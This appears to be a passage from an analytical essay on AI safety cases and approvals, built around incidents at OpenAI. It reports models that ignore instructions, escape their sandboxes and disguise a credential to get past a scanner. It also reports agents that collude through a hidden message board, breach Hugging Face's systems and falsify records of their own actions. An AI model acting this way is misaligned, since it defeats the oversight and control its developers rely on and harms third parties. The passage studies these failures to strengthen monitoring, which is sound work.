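In Zacchi's method, confidence in a claim grows gradually while the indicator stays within its limit and drops at once when the indicator breaches it. Zacchi departs from the standard rules of probability to get this fast reaction. The coding agent's developer could apply the same principle without the calculations, by suspending the agent at the first breach and restoring its access only after somebody has found the cause. *CUBICS* (2026) points out that runtime monitors typically report whether a system has broken a limit but not how likely a failure has become. A report of a breach is enough to suspend the agent, but the approver needs more information to decide whether to restore its access.

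*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) suggests comparing each new version of a system with the previous one and keeping a way to return to it. Such comparisons can miss a slow decline. If the developer accepts any update that lowers the monitor's catch rate by no more than one percentage point, ten updates could take it from 95% to 85%. The developer should therefore also compare each version with the one the approver accepted.

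Indicators can't cover a change that nobody foresaw. An expiry date helps because the approval ends unless somebody makes the argument again, even if nobody has noticed a problem. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026) uses the term "continuous recertification" for arguments and evidence that change with the system. But if the five teams only re-sign last quarter's reports, the developer will get the "paper safety" that Haddon-Cave criticised.

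### A long-running model at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes an internal approval that the company had to withdraw. OpenAI had given some employees limited, monitored access to a model designed to work alone for very long periods, but the model behaved in ways that the tests before deployment had not captured.

In one case, the model was working on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had told it to post its results only on the company's Slack. The contest instructions were to post on GitHub, a public site for sharing code, and the model followed those instead. It spent an hour finding a way out of its *sandbox*, the closed-off computing environment meant to contain it. Earlier models had stopped trying at this point. OpenAI quickly closed the post, but other entrants had already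 seen it, and six later record submissions cited it.

In another case, a scanner blocked the model after detecting a login credential. The model disguised the credential and continued, explaining to the user what it was doing. Each step could look acceptable on its own, so a monitor that judged one action at a time could miss their combined effect.

OpenAI paused access. It turned the failures into new tests, trained the model to retain its instructions during long tasks, and built a monitor that follows the whole sequence of actions. The monitor can pause a session and alert the user, who decides whether to continue. OpenAI then replayed a small set of the earlier situations with the new safeguards and restored limited access. Several weeks later, OpenAI had seen no serious attempt to get around the safeguards.

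This experience would change three premises in the coding agent's safety case. The hazard list would need an entry for an agent that keeps looking for a way past a restriction. The tests would have to run as long as real tasks do, because an agent has little time to show persistence in a short test. The monitoring premise would have to cover sequences of actions as well as single commands. The premise about incident response is better supported, because OpenAI could stop the model, although it could not recall what the model had published.

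OpenAI had stronger evidence for pausing access than for restoring it. It said the new safeguards caught "considerably more" misaligned actions in the replay but gave no figures, and the model did not always repeat its earlier behaviour. OpenAI rated every action the safeguards missed as low severity. One was a command that would have shut down every process the model had permission to stop on that machine, and it failed only because it timed out. The damage might have been minor anyway, but a severity rating should not depend on whether a command happens to time out. The new monitor also lets the user decide whether to continue, and the user is often the person who most wants the task finished.

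OpenAI's account doesn't mention a preset limit that triggered the pause. People saw something worrying and decided to pause, which worked because few employees had access and someone was watching.

### What OpenAI assumed before the Hugging Face attack

On the day it published this account, OpenAI realised that its agents had probably attacked Hugging Face. The agents had been taking cybersecurity tests with some safeguards switched off so that OpenAI could measure their full abilities. They were supposed to work separately and without internet access, but they found a way to exchange messages, got online, and broke into Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. In its first public statement, OpenAI (2026) still described the test environment as "highly isolated".

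OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and the longer technical report show that many of OpenAI's assumptions were already in doubt.

| What OpenAI assumed | What happened | Who could have known |
|---|---|---|
| The agents cannot reach the internet | Agents did so in May | A team that saw it happen in late May |
| The agents cannot communicate with one another | Agents used a shared software service as a message board from May | The team that saw this in May, and staff who investigated an alert on 27 June |
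| Repairs in early July restored isolation | Tests resumed on 7 July, and agents were online again the next day | Nobody for certain, but the findings from May and June gave reason for doubt |
| Monitoring would catch serious misbehaviour | The monitors that read models' reasoning did not run on these tests | Anyone who compared the list of monitored work with the list of running tests |

Staff investigating suspicious network activity on 27 June traced it to one of the tests and identified the message board, but the on-call team advised that the test did not have to stop. After an outage, OpenAI took the shared service offline on 5 July. According to OpenAI, the leaders handling that incident did not realise that the message board existed or how much the agents' communication mattered. They therefore fixed a set of security faults without knowing that the agents were helping one another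 find new ones. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

Other employees knew from the long-running model that a persistent agent might try to leave its sandbox. They had probably learned this before the July tests, since OpenAI had restored that model's access several weeks before 20 July. The tests also gave agents a strong reason to look for a way out, because no OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Persistent agents and unsolved tasks were dangerous together, like the Nimrod's leaking fuel and hot duct, and somebody responsible for the whole argument might have noticed the danger.

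OpenAI had a good reason to switch off the safeguards that refuse dangerous requests during the July tests, because they would have hidden what the models could do. But a monitor that only alerts staff doesn't lower a model's score, so monitoring could have stayed on. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that the company had concentrated monitoring on internal use and large training runs, which it considered the most dangerous work. Wider coverage is expensive, and OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of running the models it covers. Without that monitoring, the safety of the July tests depended mostly on isolation.

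### What the investigators found and what OpenAI changed

The outside investigation provides little evidence about the organisation. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, studied the agents on behalf of METR and Redwood Research. Their agreement with OpenAI excluded from their review the effectiveness of the company's safeguards, its own investigation and its planned repairs. It also let the company redact non-public information. Their report therefore can't be used to confirm OpenAI's account of who knew what.

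Two of their findings still matter for safety cases. In about 7% of the transcripts, agents had falsified some records of their own actions, apparently as small experiments. The logging module in the coding agent's case guarantees that every action reaches the monitor, but it would also have to guarantee that the records are true. Wijk and colleagues also found that more than 90% of the 533 agents active on the message board during the attack quickly joined in. A developer that runs thirty copies of an agent therefore can't treat them as independent risks.

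The main source on the organisation's part in the failure is OpenAI itself. OpenAI admitted that weaknesses in how it passed on and responded to early warnings had contributed. It did not explain why the observation from May never reached the leaders who needed it, and said it was still reviewing its procedures. Managers look better if information got lost than if they ignored it. If The New York Times is right about the two employees' emails, top executives knew that monitoring was weak, even if they had never heard of the message board.

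After the attack, OpenAI stopped frontier models in its research clusters from running code or using tools that could reach the internet, then examined each type of work before letting it resume. It now requires monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in reinforcement learning or tests. For the most severe alerts, OpenAI expects responders to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This reverses the default in June, when a test continued unless staff had a reason to stop it. The company also promised clearer rules on which teams must respond, who can stop a run and who can approve a restart.

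By November, OpenAI said it should not rely on sandboxing alone. It trained frontier models without live internet access and had teams of its strongest models continually try to break out. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that a central control can now stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

OpenAI tested its new monitoring on the recorded activity from July. The system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. The result is weaker evidence than it looks, because OpenAI had used lessons from the incident to improve the monitor's detection of this kind of behaviour.

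A breach in September was a fairer test because nobody knew about it beforehand. Isolation failed again when a model in training reached the internet through a network misconfiguration, but this time monitoring worked. Business Today reports that the monitoring system flagged the breach within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. OpenAI then halted training and testing of its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家.

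### Repairs after the event

With both the long-running model and the Hugging Face attack, a failure revealed a false premise, which OpenAI then corrected. A critic could object that a safety case revised in this way can never really fail, because the developer responds to any problem by adding a test and continuing to use the case. The revised case would cover the last accident but might not anticipate the next.

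The developer can also revise the limits. In April 2025, OpenAI changed its Preparedness Framework so that it could release even a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one, Fortune (2025) reported. Until then, it had said it would not release anything above medium risk. OpenAI called the framework "a living document", and by August 2026 the company was rewriting it again as its models approached or crossed the thresholds, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

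A limit set in advance can stop a company before an accident. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached the critical level. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's framework had committed it to pausing development at that threshold, and that Astra had played no part in the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI paused without waiting for proof that Astra was dangerous. But the attack had happened less than a month earlier, so it is hard to tell how far the pause was due to the written limit and how far to the shock of the attack.

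Preset limits constrain the developer only if it can't relax them when they become inconvenient. The coding agent's developer could let anyone responsible for a premise tighten its limit at any time, but relax it only when the approval comes up for renewal, with written reasons and the old limit on record. A team that can't undo a strict limit for three months may be tempted to propose a loose one, so reviewers would have to examine the limits as well as the evidence. Short approvals also leave reviewers less time for each renewal.

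The approver should also keep count of the repairs. One unforeseen failure may be bad luck, but three repairs in three months, each for a hazard that nobody had listed, are good evidence that the hazard list is not complete enough. A fourth repair would not restore the first of the five premises, that the list is complete enough, so she should refuse to renew the approval until the threat modellers have found out why they keep missing hazards.
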